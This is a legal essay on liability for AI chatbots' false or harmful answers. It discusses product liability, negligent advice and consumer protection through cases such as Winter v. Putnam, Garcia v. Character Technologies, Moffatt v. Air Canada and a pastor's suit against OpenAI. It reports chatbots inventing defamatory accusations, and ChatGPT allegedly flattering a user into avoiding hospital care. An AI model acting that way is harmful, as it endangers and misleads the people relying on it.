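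The other test weighs the product's risks against its usefulness. A design fails if the maker could have reduced the foreseeable risks by adopting a feasible safer design without making the product too much less useful. Suppose a system answers ten million questions a year about wild mushrooms, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a poisoning that costs $200,000. The total harm is $20 million. An extra check costs five cents an answer, or $500,000, and prevents half the poisonings. It also makes the system refuse two million questions it would have answered correctly, and users would have valued each answer at a dollar. The check then costs $2.5 million and saves $10 million, so leaving it out looks like a defect. If users valued each of those answers at ten dollars, the check would cost $20.5 million, and leaving it out would not look like a defect.

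Juries rarely have such exact numbers, but the example shows that strict liability for design defects is less strict than its name suggests. Asking whether a maker should have chosen a safer design is close to asking whether it took reasonable care. The claimant is still better off than in an ordinary negligence case, because they can use the product itself as evidence and need not show what particular employees did or thought.

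### What a safer chatbot might look like

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, suggested specific precautions in a 2023 Volokh Conspiracy post, *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A system could check that any quotation it attributes to someone exists in its training data. If that wasn't feasible, it could stop using quotation marks outside fiction, because the marks make an invented remark look real.

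Volokh also proposed that a system recheck its answer whenever the answer seems to accuse someone of misconduct. When he asked ChatGPT for American law professors convicted of crimes, it named a real professor as having faced allegations of plagiarism. It withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail, but a reader who stopped at the first answer would not have seen the retraction. If a follow-up question can expose the error, the system could run that check before showing the answer.

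Developers could also train models to abstain when they are unsure, or have a system decline to call any wild mushroom safe from a description alone. Artificial Analysis' results suggest that abstention is feasible, but a competitor's better score does not prove that a model is defective, because the safer model might be slower, cost more or refuse too many reasonable questions. Volokh accepts that some proposed designs would fail for reasons like these.

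He also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed many kinds of harmful output without mentioning libel, defamation or reputation. That omission is useful evidence for a claimant, because a company can't easily argue that it weighed a risk sensibly if it never considered that risk.

### Why the mushroom guide was not a product

The main obstacle to the product view is a rule that the information in a product is not itself a product. The leading American case involved a claim much like Sentence B, "This mushroom is safe to eat". In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild species to eat. They became critically ill, and both needed liver transplants. They sued G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States but had not written or edited the text.

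In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. The court said that a book's ideas and expression are not a product, though its paper and print may be. It feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing what they know, and quoted a New York court that had asked whether anyone would still write about cutting trees or keeping bees.

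The plaintiffs suggested limiting strict liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges did not think they could draw that line clearly. They also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books.

The plaintiffs' better argument drew on aviation cases. Pilots use printed charts to land in poor visibility, and several courts had treated those charts as products. In Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981), the same appeals court considered a chart for landing at Las Vegas, where an airliner had crashed in 1964. Every figure on the chart was correct, but it showed two views of the approach, one covering fifteen miles and the other three, as though they were drawn to the same scale. The judges accepted that this made the chart defective.

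Brocklesby v. United States (1985) concerned a cargo plane that flew into a mountain in Alaska. The mistake was in the government's landing procedure, which Jeppesen had turned into a chart. Jeppesen argued that it had only passed on what the government had written, but the court held that the chart was Jeppesen's own product.

The Winter judges explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass. Both are technical tools, and a faulty compass can lead a walker over a cliff. They thought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was more like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong in the same category as the compass.

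This distinction is not very convincing. Someone using a mushroom guide in a wood does much the same thing as a pilot using a chart. Both compare the page with what they see and act on the result. The judges' concern about free speech is a stronger basis for the decision, and a chatbot company would rely on the same concern today.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), holding that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a severe skin reaction. The court reasoned that a product's defects must lie in its own characteristics, such as its presentation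 or use, and that the advice concerned horseradish rather than the newspaper. It classed the advice as a service, which the EU's strict liability rules did not cover, but left the reader free to sue on other grounds, such as fault.

### Is a chatbot more like the book or the chart?

A chatbot resembles the book in its breadth. Charts have one purpose and a clear standard of accuracy, while people ask chatbots about everything from tax law to how to live. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that strict liability would first remove some of the most useful answers, such as how to identify a cavity or choose bathroom cleaning chemicals, because people act on them. This argument fairly extends the worry in Winter, since readers would lose access to information even though the model has no thoughts of its own to suppress.

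In other ways a chatbot is more like the chart. Putnam sold copies of someone else's book, whereas a developer builds the system that produces the answer. Users treat that system as a tool, describing their circumstances and getting back a result meant for them. Its errors can also resemble those in the chart cases. Google's AI Mode turned accurate facts about one man into a false accusation against the Aachen doctor, similar to how the Las Vegas chart turned correct figures into a misleading picture. An overview that repeats a mistake on a web page is closer to the Alaskan chart.

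The Winter judges' remark about software is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a route planner. A route planner that sends a lorry under a low bridge has clearly failed to do what it was designed for, but a company could say that its chatbot was designed to write plausible text, and did so. That answer would be easier to accept if companies did not also advertise their chatbots as a way to get information.

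It makes most sense to decide the question by the task. An app sold for identifying mushrooms is close to a chart, even if it runs on a language model, while a general chatbot discussing the history of mushroom cookery is close to a book. When the same chatbot tells someone whether to eat the mushrooms they have picked, it performs the same task as the app, and there is little reason to treat it differently because it has other uses. The drawback is that developers of general systems would have less warning of when strict liability might apply to them.

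### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, not a false statement. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app that lets people converse with invented or imitated personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

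In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the companies asked the judge to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. At that stage an American court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to continue.

The judge ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms programmed into the characters, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The judge thought the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these alleged defects. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit someone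 and the victim blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. That complaint was about how the app worked, not the ideas it contained.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The claim for failure to warn also survived, but the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress did not.

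In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

Commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, objects that Garcia's case was really about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, however her lawyers framed it. This objection is stronger against claims about false statements than against Garcia's. If an app for children never checks users' ages, one can describe that shortcoming without reading any conversations. But if a claimant says a chatbot lacked a way to catch false answers, one has to look at what an answer said, and whether it was true, to see that anything went wrong. A court that followed Garcia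 closely could easily decide that such a claim concerned expressions within the app.

### The suits against OpenAI

Plaintiffs have since brought many more suits, mostly over conversations that allegedly harmed the user. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions. In another, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss that case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

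On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued the company in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states complain of dangerous medical advice as well as encouragement of delusions and violence, so their cases partly concern false information.

A suit by a Florida pastor is closer to the mushroom case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he alleges ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. If he can prove this, he has the kind of physical injury that product liability is meant to compensate. He would still have to deal with Winter, because his complaint is that the information was wrong.

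These are allegations, not findings. Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, plaintiffs must still prove more than that. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defendants' side, points to injury, causation and a feasible alternative design. Causation could be especially hard to prove in a case like the pastor's, since a company can argue that he might have delayed anyway.

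### The new European rules

The European Union has settled by legislation part of what American courts are still arguing about. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but because the standard is what people are entitled to expect, a company cannot lower it simply by getting the public used to bad products.

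The lawmakers kept the old distinction between a product and its content. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a directive's binding articles, they wrote that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A developer will argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. If so, the directive covers an AI system that crashes a car but not one that tells someone to eat a death cap mushroom.

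There is a reasonable case against reading it so narrowly. The software generates the answer rather than opening a stored file, and according to the recital, software can cause damage through its execution. The lawmakers also treated some flows of information as parts of a product, such as the traffic data that a navigation system needs. Elsewhere they wrote that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The reasoning about the horseradish does not transfer easily, because a newspaper can still function without its health column, while a chatbot that gave no answers would be useless. The case for including harmful answers seems slightly stronger, but the wording leaves real doubt, which the Court of Justice will probably have to resolve.

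The directive makes it much easier for claimants to prove a defect. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. A claimant could argue that calling a deadly mushroom edible is as obvious a malfunction as an exploding bottle, though a company would reply that occasional errors are normal for this kind of software.

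Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its connection to the injury. The claimant then need only show that the defect or connection is likely, and does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to qualify. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A company can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence looks weak for hallucinations, which developers have discussed openly for years. But releasing a better model does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

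The directive is much less helpful on losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Lost income counts if it results from one of these. The lawmakers expressly excluded pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury or damage to property. The list is exhaustive and does not include harm to reputation. Only human beings can claim, so a company cannot use the directive to recover lost business.

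One possible exception is a person who becomes ill because of a false accusation. If an AI system called a doctor a criminal and he developed a diagnosed depressive illness as a result, he would have suffered a listed kind of damage, and the text does not require the injured person to be the product's user. He would still have to overcome the rule about information.

Systems already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but perhaps not for long, because an update that substantially changes a product and increases its risks can make it a new product. The new rules will also take effect unevenly, because each EU country has to turn the directive into national law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, as of 4 December, the Austrian government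 had not yet put its bill before parliament.

### Proposals that have not become law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the cases that product liability leaves out. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in ordinary negligence claims about AI, whatever losses national law allowed people to recover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. But the AI Act does little for injured people, because it mainly regulates what companies must do and does not set out who owes damages to whom.

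US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a later push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability, though their main concern was cyberattacks by AI agents. For now, American claimants depend on state law and on how judges read cases like Winter.

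### Product liability for damaged reputations

Product liability as it stands offers less to people whose reputations are harmed. Nina Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), proposed extending it to them. American defamation law depends on a state of mind that is hard to attribute to a chatbot or its developers. Courts have long applied product liability to harm that no one intended, so Brown suggested using it either as a separate claim or to decide who was at fault within a defamation case.

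Brown argues that a model has a design defect if its design makes defamatory statements likely. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed Brown's article for Jotwell in 2024, lists its examples: training a model on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational material over accurate material, neglecting to reduce hallucinations, and failing to test the system. MacIsaac's lawyers made a similar allegation against Google, but no court considered it.

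Product liability mostly compensates people for physical injury and property damage, so a court would have to extend the law a long way to cover these claims, although Brown does not think the American rule against recovering pure economic loss would block them. The proposal might also look like a way around the Constitution, because it might let a public figure avoid having to prove actual malice by calling the falsehood a design defect. Kaminski doubts that the approach would survive the Supreme Court's recent insistence on intent in free speech cases such as Counterman v. Colorado (2023), where the court required proof of a speaker's state of mind before punishing threats. She still sees some room in that decision for Brown's argument.

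In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh also points out that juries may misjudge whether a safer design was feasible, and that even successful defences are expensive. Rich companies could bear that expense more easily than new ones. As under the publisher view, fear of lawsuits could suppress true statements about real people. Because a system can't reliably tell who is a public figure, precautions meant to protect private people could also weaken its answers about politicians.

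Volokh replies that the same complaints apply to design liability in general, and that the law does not excuse the makers of driverless cars in order to encourage innovation. He considers the question hard. A car crash seems worse than most libels, which is some reason for more caution in extending strict liability to reputational harm.

Brown's second suggestion, using design standards to judge fault within a defamation case, is much easier to defend than a separate product claim. Defamation law already compensates people for damaged reputations, so courts would not have to expand the losses that product liability covers or decide whether an answer is a product. A private person would try to show that a reasonable developer would have taken some feasible precaution, such as rechecking accusations. A public figure would still have to prove actual malice. However, this version gives up the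 product view's main attraction, liability without proof of fault.

### What the view means for the mushroom eater and the firm

The person who ate the mushroom after reading Sentence B has a bodily injury, which is the kind of harm that product liability covers best. Their case would be stronger if it focused on the system rather than the single sentence. An expert could ask the system the same question a thousand times and count how often it calls the poisonous species safe. If it did so in thirty of the answers, and a simple check would have caught most of them, that would be good evidence of a defective design. The same test would help the company if it showed that the error was extremely rare.

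In the United States the company would cite Winter in its defence, and the result might depend on whether the judge saw the system as a tool for identifying mushrooms or as an encyclopaedia. In the EU the parties would argue over whether the system's answer was information or the behaviour of software. If the claimant won that argument, they could recover medical costs and lost earnings. A general notice that the system makes mistakes would not in itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

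European law also deals fairly well with the chain of companies. Suppose the person had used a foraging app built on another company's model. The app company counts as a manufacturer because it produced the app, and the model's developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. The person could recover the full amount from either. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the app's design or instructions caused the defect, for example because the app company had told the model never to express doubt.

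Firm X gets very little from the product view. Sentence A, "Firm X settled a fraud case with the state", lost Firm X a customer but injured nobody and damaged no property. The EU directive does not compensate firms, and American courts would probably treat the cancelled order as pure economic loss. The purchasing manager's company would be in no better position if it lost money because it believed the sentence and switched to a more expensive supplier. Its reputation was not damaged and it suffered no injury, so its best hope is to show that someone gave it information carelessly.

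## The view that a false answer is careless advice

A client can sue an accountant who gives them the wrong tax deadline if a competent accountant would have got it right, even though the accountant has not lied or sold a defective product. On the adviser view, a company owes similar care to people who rely on what its AI system tells them.

The best argument for this view is that people use these systems much as they would use a human adviser. They describe their circumstances, ask a question and get an answer written for them, often with no easy way to check it. The company built the system to answer such questions and knows much more than its users about where the system fails. Courts have long expected reasonable care from human advisers in that position.

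This view is also less demanding of companies than strict liability would be. A careful adviser does not have to pay for every mistake, so a company that tested its system properly could owe nothing for a wrong answer. No one has to decide whether the software believed what it wrote, because the carelessness can lie in how people designed, tested or deployed it.

### From fraud to carelessness

English law was slow to compensate people who lost money through careless words. Derry v Peek (1889) concerned a Plymouth tramway company whose prospectus said it had the right to use steam power. In fact it needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, and the directors assumed it would get it. The Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares because of the prospectus, sued the directors for deceit.

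The House of Lords ruled for the directors because they had honestly believed the statement. Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent only if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. Poor grounds for a belief may suggest that the belief was not honest, but they do not amount to fraud. Parliament changed the rule for prospectuses the following year, but for most other statements, someone who had no contract with a careless speaker still had no claim.

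That changed with Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether a client called Easipower could pay its bills, so its bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller. Heller replied free of charge that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower then collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000.

The Lords held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care, even without a contract, if the recipient reasonably trusts them to be careful and the giver knows, or ought to know, this. Lord Reid said that a person in Heller's position could say nothing, answer while disclaiming responsibility, or simply answer, and that someone who simply answers accepts some responsibility for taking care. Heller had taken the second course by heading its letter "without responsibility", so the agency lost.

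A developer has much the same choices. It can train its system to decline a question, answer with a warning, or answer plainly. Whether a general notice about mistakes protects a company as well as Heller's heading protected the bank depends partly on whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer despite the notice.

Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 goes further when a false statement persuades someone to make a contract with whoever made the statement. The party that made the statement must pay for the resulting loss unless it proves that it believed the statement, and had reasonable grounds to believe it, until the contract was made. In Howard Marine v Ogden (1978), the owners of two barges told a customer that each could carry 1,600 tonnes. Their manager had relied on an incorrect figure in Lloyd's Register, a respected reference work. The true figure was 1,055 tonnes,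 and the manager had seen documents containing the correct information. A majority of the Court of Appeal held the owners liable because they had not proved reasonable grounds for their belief.

This defence may be hard to use when a chatbot makes the statement. If an English travel company's chatbot invents a free airport transfer and a customer books because of it, nobody at the company believed the claim was true. Read literally, the Act would leave the company without this defence, however carefully it had tested the system. A court might accept a reasonable belief that the chatbot was generally reliable, but that is not quite what the section says. Section 2(2) also lets a court award damages instead of cancelling a contract, even if the misrepresentation was innocent.

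### The American rules

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American case law in works called Restatements. They do not bind courts, but courts often adopt them. Four sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts are relevant to false answers.

| Section | What the claimant must show | Fault | Loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552 | Someone with a business or financial interest supplied false information to guide others in their business dealings, and the claimant justifiably relied on it | Negligence | Money |
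| 552C | The other party to a sale, rental or exchange misstated an important fact to influence the claimant, who justifiably relied on it | None needed | Money, up to the difference in value between what the claimant gave and received |
| 311 | Someone gave false information, and a person reasonably acted on it | Negligence | Physical harm to that person or to others whom the action foreseeably endangered |
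| 402B | A business misstated to the public an important fact about goods it sells, and a consumer justifiably relied on it | None needed | Physical harm to the consumer |

Suppose a car dealer's chatbot wrongly says that a used car has never been in a crash, so a buyer pays $3,000 more than the car is worth. In a state that follows section 552C, the buyer could recover the $3,000 even if the dealer had been careful. If the chatbot on the dealer's public website overstated how much the car could safely tow and the buyer was injured as a result, section 402B might apply.

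Both rules concern sellers who misdescribe what they are selling or exchanging. A general chatbot mostly answers questions about things its developer isn't selling, so the developer is more likely to face a claim under section 552 or 311, which require the claimant to prove negligence. Section 552 is limited to guidance in business dealings, so it fits a question about a supplier better than one about a family holiday.

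### Why only some readers can sue

Courts restrict who can sue over careless words because a single statement can reach many people. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), an accounting firm had certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 certified copies. The accounts showed that the company was worth more than $1 million, but it was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company the accountants had not known about, lent Stern money after seeing the accounts and lost it when Stern collapsed.

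New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a new trial on fraud, because a jury might find that the accountants had certified the accounts without genuinely believing they were accurate.

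Nine years earlier, in Glanzer v. Shepard, Cardozo had reached a different result. A seller of beans had hired public weighers and asked them to send a copy of their certificate to the buyer, who overpaid because the stated weight was wrong. The buyer could sue because the weighers knew who would use the certificate and why. Section 552 adopts a version of this distinction, under which information suppliers owe a duty only to people they intend to guide, or know the recipient intends to guide, and only for the kind of transaction they have in mind.

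Cardozo's worry applies less to chatbots than one might expect. Thousands of strangers may read a single auditor's certificate, but a chatbot usually writes each answer for one person, who may have an account and may have explained exactly what they plan to do. That makes the company more like the weighers than the accountants. Its total liability could still be enormous because it gives so many answers, but a hospital with a million patients owes care to each of them.

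### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision to treat a chatbot's answer as careless advice involved Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in their immediate family. Its chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that said the airline did not accept claims after travel.

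Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price, applied for the reduction on 17 November and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. Moffatt then brought a claim, without a lawyer, to a British Columbia tribunal for small disputes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the duty arose from the commercial relationship between a company and its customer.

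Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. News reports often attribute the separate-entity argument to the airline, but the wording is Rivers's.

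On care, Rivers noted that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable for much the same reason. The airline also cited terms in its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage, but did not supply the relevant part, so it could not prove that the terms protected it.

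An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. After adding taxes and charges, Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The decision contains two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour, and its itemised figures give damages of $670.88.

The result seems right, since a customer who asks an airline about its own refund policy should be able to trust the reply. The reasoning on negligence is weaker, because Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and inferred carelessness mostly from the contradiction and the airline's failure to explain it. If every unexplained error counts as carelessness, the rule is close to strict liability. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called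 the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

Moffatt may not have involved a hallucination. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the answer may well have been an outdated prewritten reply. The case is therefore a better guide to a company's responsibility for its website than to what counts as care in running a language model.

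### Businesses and their chatbots after Moffatt

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a Legal Statement on liability for AI harms under English law. It supports the same view for businesses that let a chatbot speak for them. The statement does not bind judges, but 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that it aims to give some early certainty where few cases have reached the courts.

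According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce thinks liability is more likely if a business presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts its output, or publishes the output without adequate oversight. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* adds that a business may also be liable if it states or implies that the output is accurate. Air Canada would probably meet the first condition, since customers use an airline's chatbot to find out what the airline will do.

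The taskforce also says that the negligence will often lie more in human decisions about design, testing and deployment than in the output. This fills the gap in Moffatt, because a claimant could ask whether the airline had tested the chatbot on its refund rules, or updated it when the policy changed, without having to find an employee who saw the false answer.

The taskforce is more cautious about holding developers liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports its view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. How far this protects them depends largely on what counts as unforeseeable. A developer can hardly predict which refund policy an airline's chatbot will get wrong, but it can foresee that people will ask a general chatbot about chest pains.

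In a decision reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a different approach to a general chatbot. The chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and, when the user objected, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the company that ran it and lost. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, and that a user harmed by a false answer had to prove fault.

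The contrast with Moffatt makes sense. An airline sets its own refund policy and can easily check its chatbot's answers against it, and customers have good reason to treat those answers as the airline's own. A company that offers a general chatbot has no special knowledge of university campuses, and few people would think it had authorised the software to promise them money.

### Does a general chatbot owe care to strangers?

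The law professor Jane Bambauer considered this problem in a 2023 article, *Negligent AI Speech: Some Thoughts About Duty*. The article starts with the fact that people have always given each other bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale. Most of this gives nobody a legal claim, because the law does not generally require strangers to be careful in what they say to each other.

Bambauer's answer depends on the relationship between the parties. A doctor owes a patient careful advice because they have a special relationship, while someone who writes a health book usually owes readers no such duty. James (2023), in *Negligent AI Speech*, quotes Bambauer's suggestion that courts start by presuming that, for the purposes of duty, AI output is like Google search results or mass media products. A court that did so would often reject a negligence claim before considering how careful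 the company had been, as the appeals court did in the mushroom guide case.

Treating false answers as careless advice could, like strict liability, lead companies to withhold useful answers for fear of lawsuits. Losing medical and legal answers would especially hurt people who can't afford a doctor or lawyer.

But the comparison with search results and books weakens as the conversation becomes more personal. A book's author does not know that a reader takes blood-pressure tablets and felt faint this morning. If someone tells a chatbot both things and asks whether to go to hospital, the exchange looks much more like a consultation. The company may not have a doctor's training, but it offers a service that responds to individual symptoms, and it can foresee that people will act on the response.

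Recognising a duty of care would not make the company liable for every bad answer. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines and gets 100 dangerously wrong, while careful human advisers answering the same questions would have made 500 such mistakes. The company might well have taken reasonable care. Its defence would be weaker if its staff had known that most of the errors concerned one drug and had done nothing.

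The most sensible approach is probably to keep Bambauer's presumption for general questions and drop it when a company invites people to seek individual advice on matters where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave some uncertainty, since conversations can drift between general questions and individual advice. Courts already deal with a similar problem when a doctor gives casual advice at a party.

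### The pastor's suit

The suit by the Florida pastor Scott Winters involves that sort of drift. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), the pastor began using ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in June 2024 for everyday questions and Bible study, and later uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first advised him to see a doctor about his symptoms, but did so less often as he came to rely on it.

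In June 2025 a dizzy spell forced him to stop mid-sermon. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he should go to hospital, it praised him for choosing a calm recovery at home. On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in his lungs caused by blood clots. His doctors attributed it to his lack of movement.

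These allegations fit the adviser view closely, yet none of the pastor's eight claims is for negligent misrepresentation. Four concern ChatGPT's design and warnings, two under strict liability and two in negligence. The others allege negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine, unfair competition, carelessness by Altman in taking charge of safety work, and invasion of privacy. The complaint doesn't explain the omission. One possible reason is that California treats negligent misrepresentation as a form of deceit, which involves asserting a fact without reasonable grounds for believing it, so his lawyers would have had to argue about whether OpenAI had asserted anything.

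The complaint's licensing claim, which cites a ban on practising medicine without a licence, comes closest to treating ChatGPT as an adviser. California law presumes a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. If a court applied this presumption, OpenAI would have to prove it had taken due care. OpenAI could reply that it supplied a general tool and did not practise medicine.

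The complaint also relies on a newer California law against AI systems that imply they have a health care licence. That claim looks weak because, according to the complaint itself, the law took effect around 1 January 2026, more than five months after the embolism.

The pastor's lawyers cite a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January, to show that the danger is real. Researchers gave it 60 medical scenarios under 16 sets of conditions, and it missed more than half of the emergencies. The study is useful evidence that the problem is serious, but it does not show what OpenAI should have known in mid-2025 about an earlier product.

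An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. That is a fair point about a single answer to a general question, but it is less persuasive if ChatGPT really did spend weeks giving a man a diagnosis and a recovery plan.

The pastor wants the court to order OpenAI to make its systems refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment. This goes further than the adviser view requires, because a careful adviser can answer many health questions and still tell someone with certain symptoms to call an ambulance.

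Other families have made similar allegations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a suit alleging that a student followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that the system designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive. Both complaints describe advice about what a particular person should take, which weakens the comparison with a book.

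### Deceptive practices

Consumer protection law can also apply to misleading answers, often without proof of intent or carelessness. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a business practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Most states have similar laws, though some require intent or knowledge for certain violations or penalties. The pastor's unfair competition claim alleges that OpenAI's practices were likely to deceive reasonable consumers.

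European law can apply to even a single mistake. In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC had given a customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period, and he ended up paying two providers at once. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this could be a misleading commercial practice even though the company had not intended to mislead, only one customer was affected, and he could have found the right date himself. An airline whose chatbot misstated its refund policy to a European customer would have trouble arguing that its case was different.

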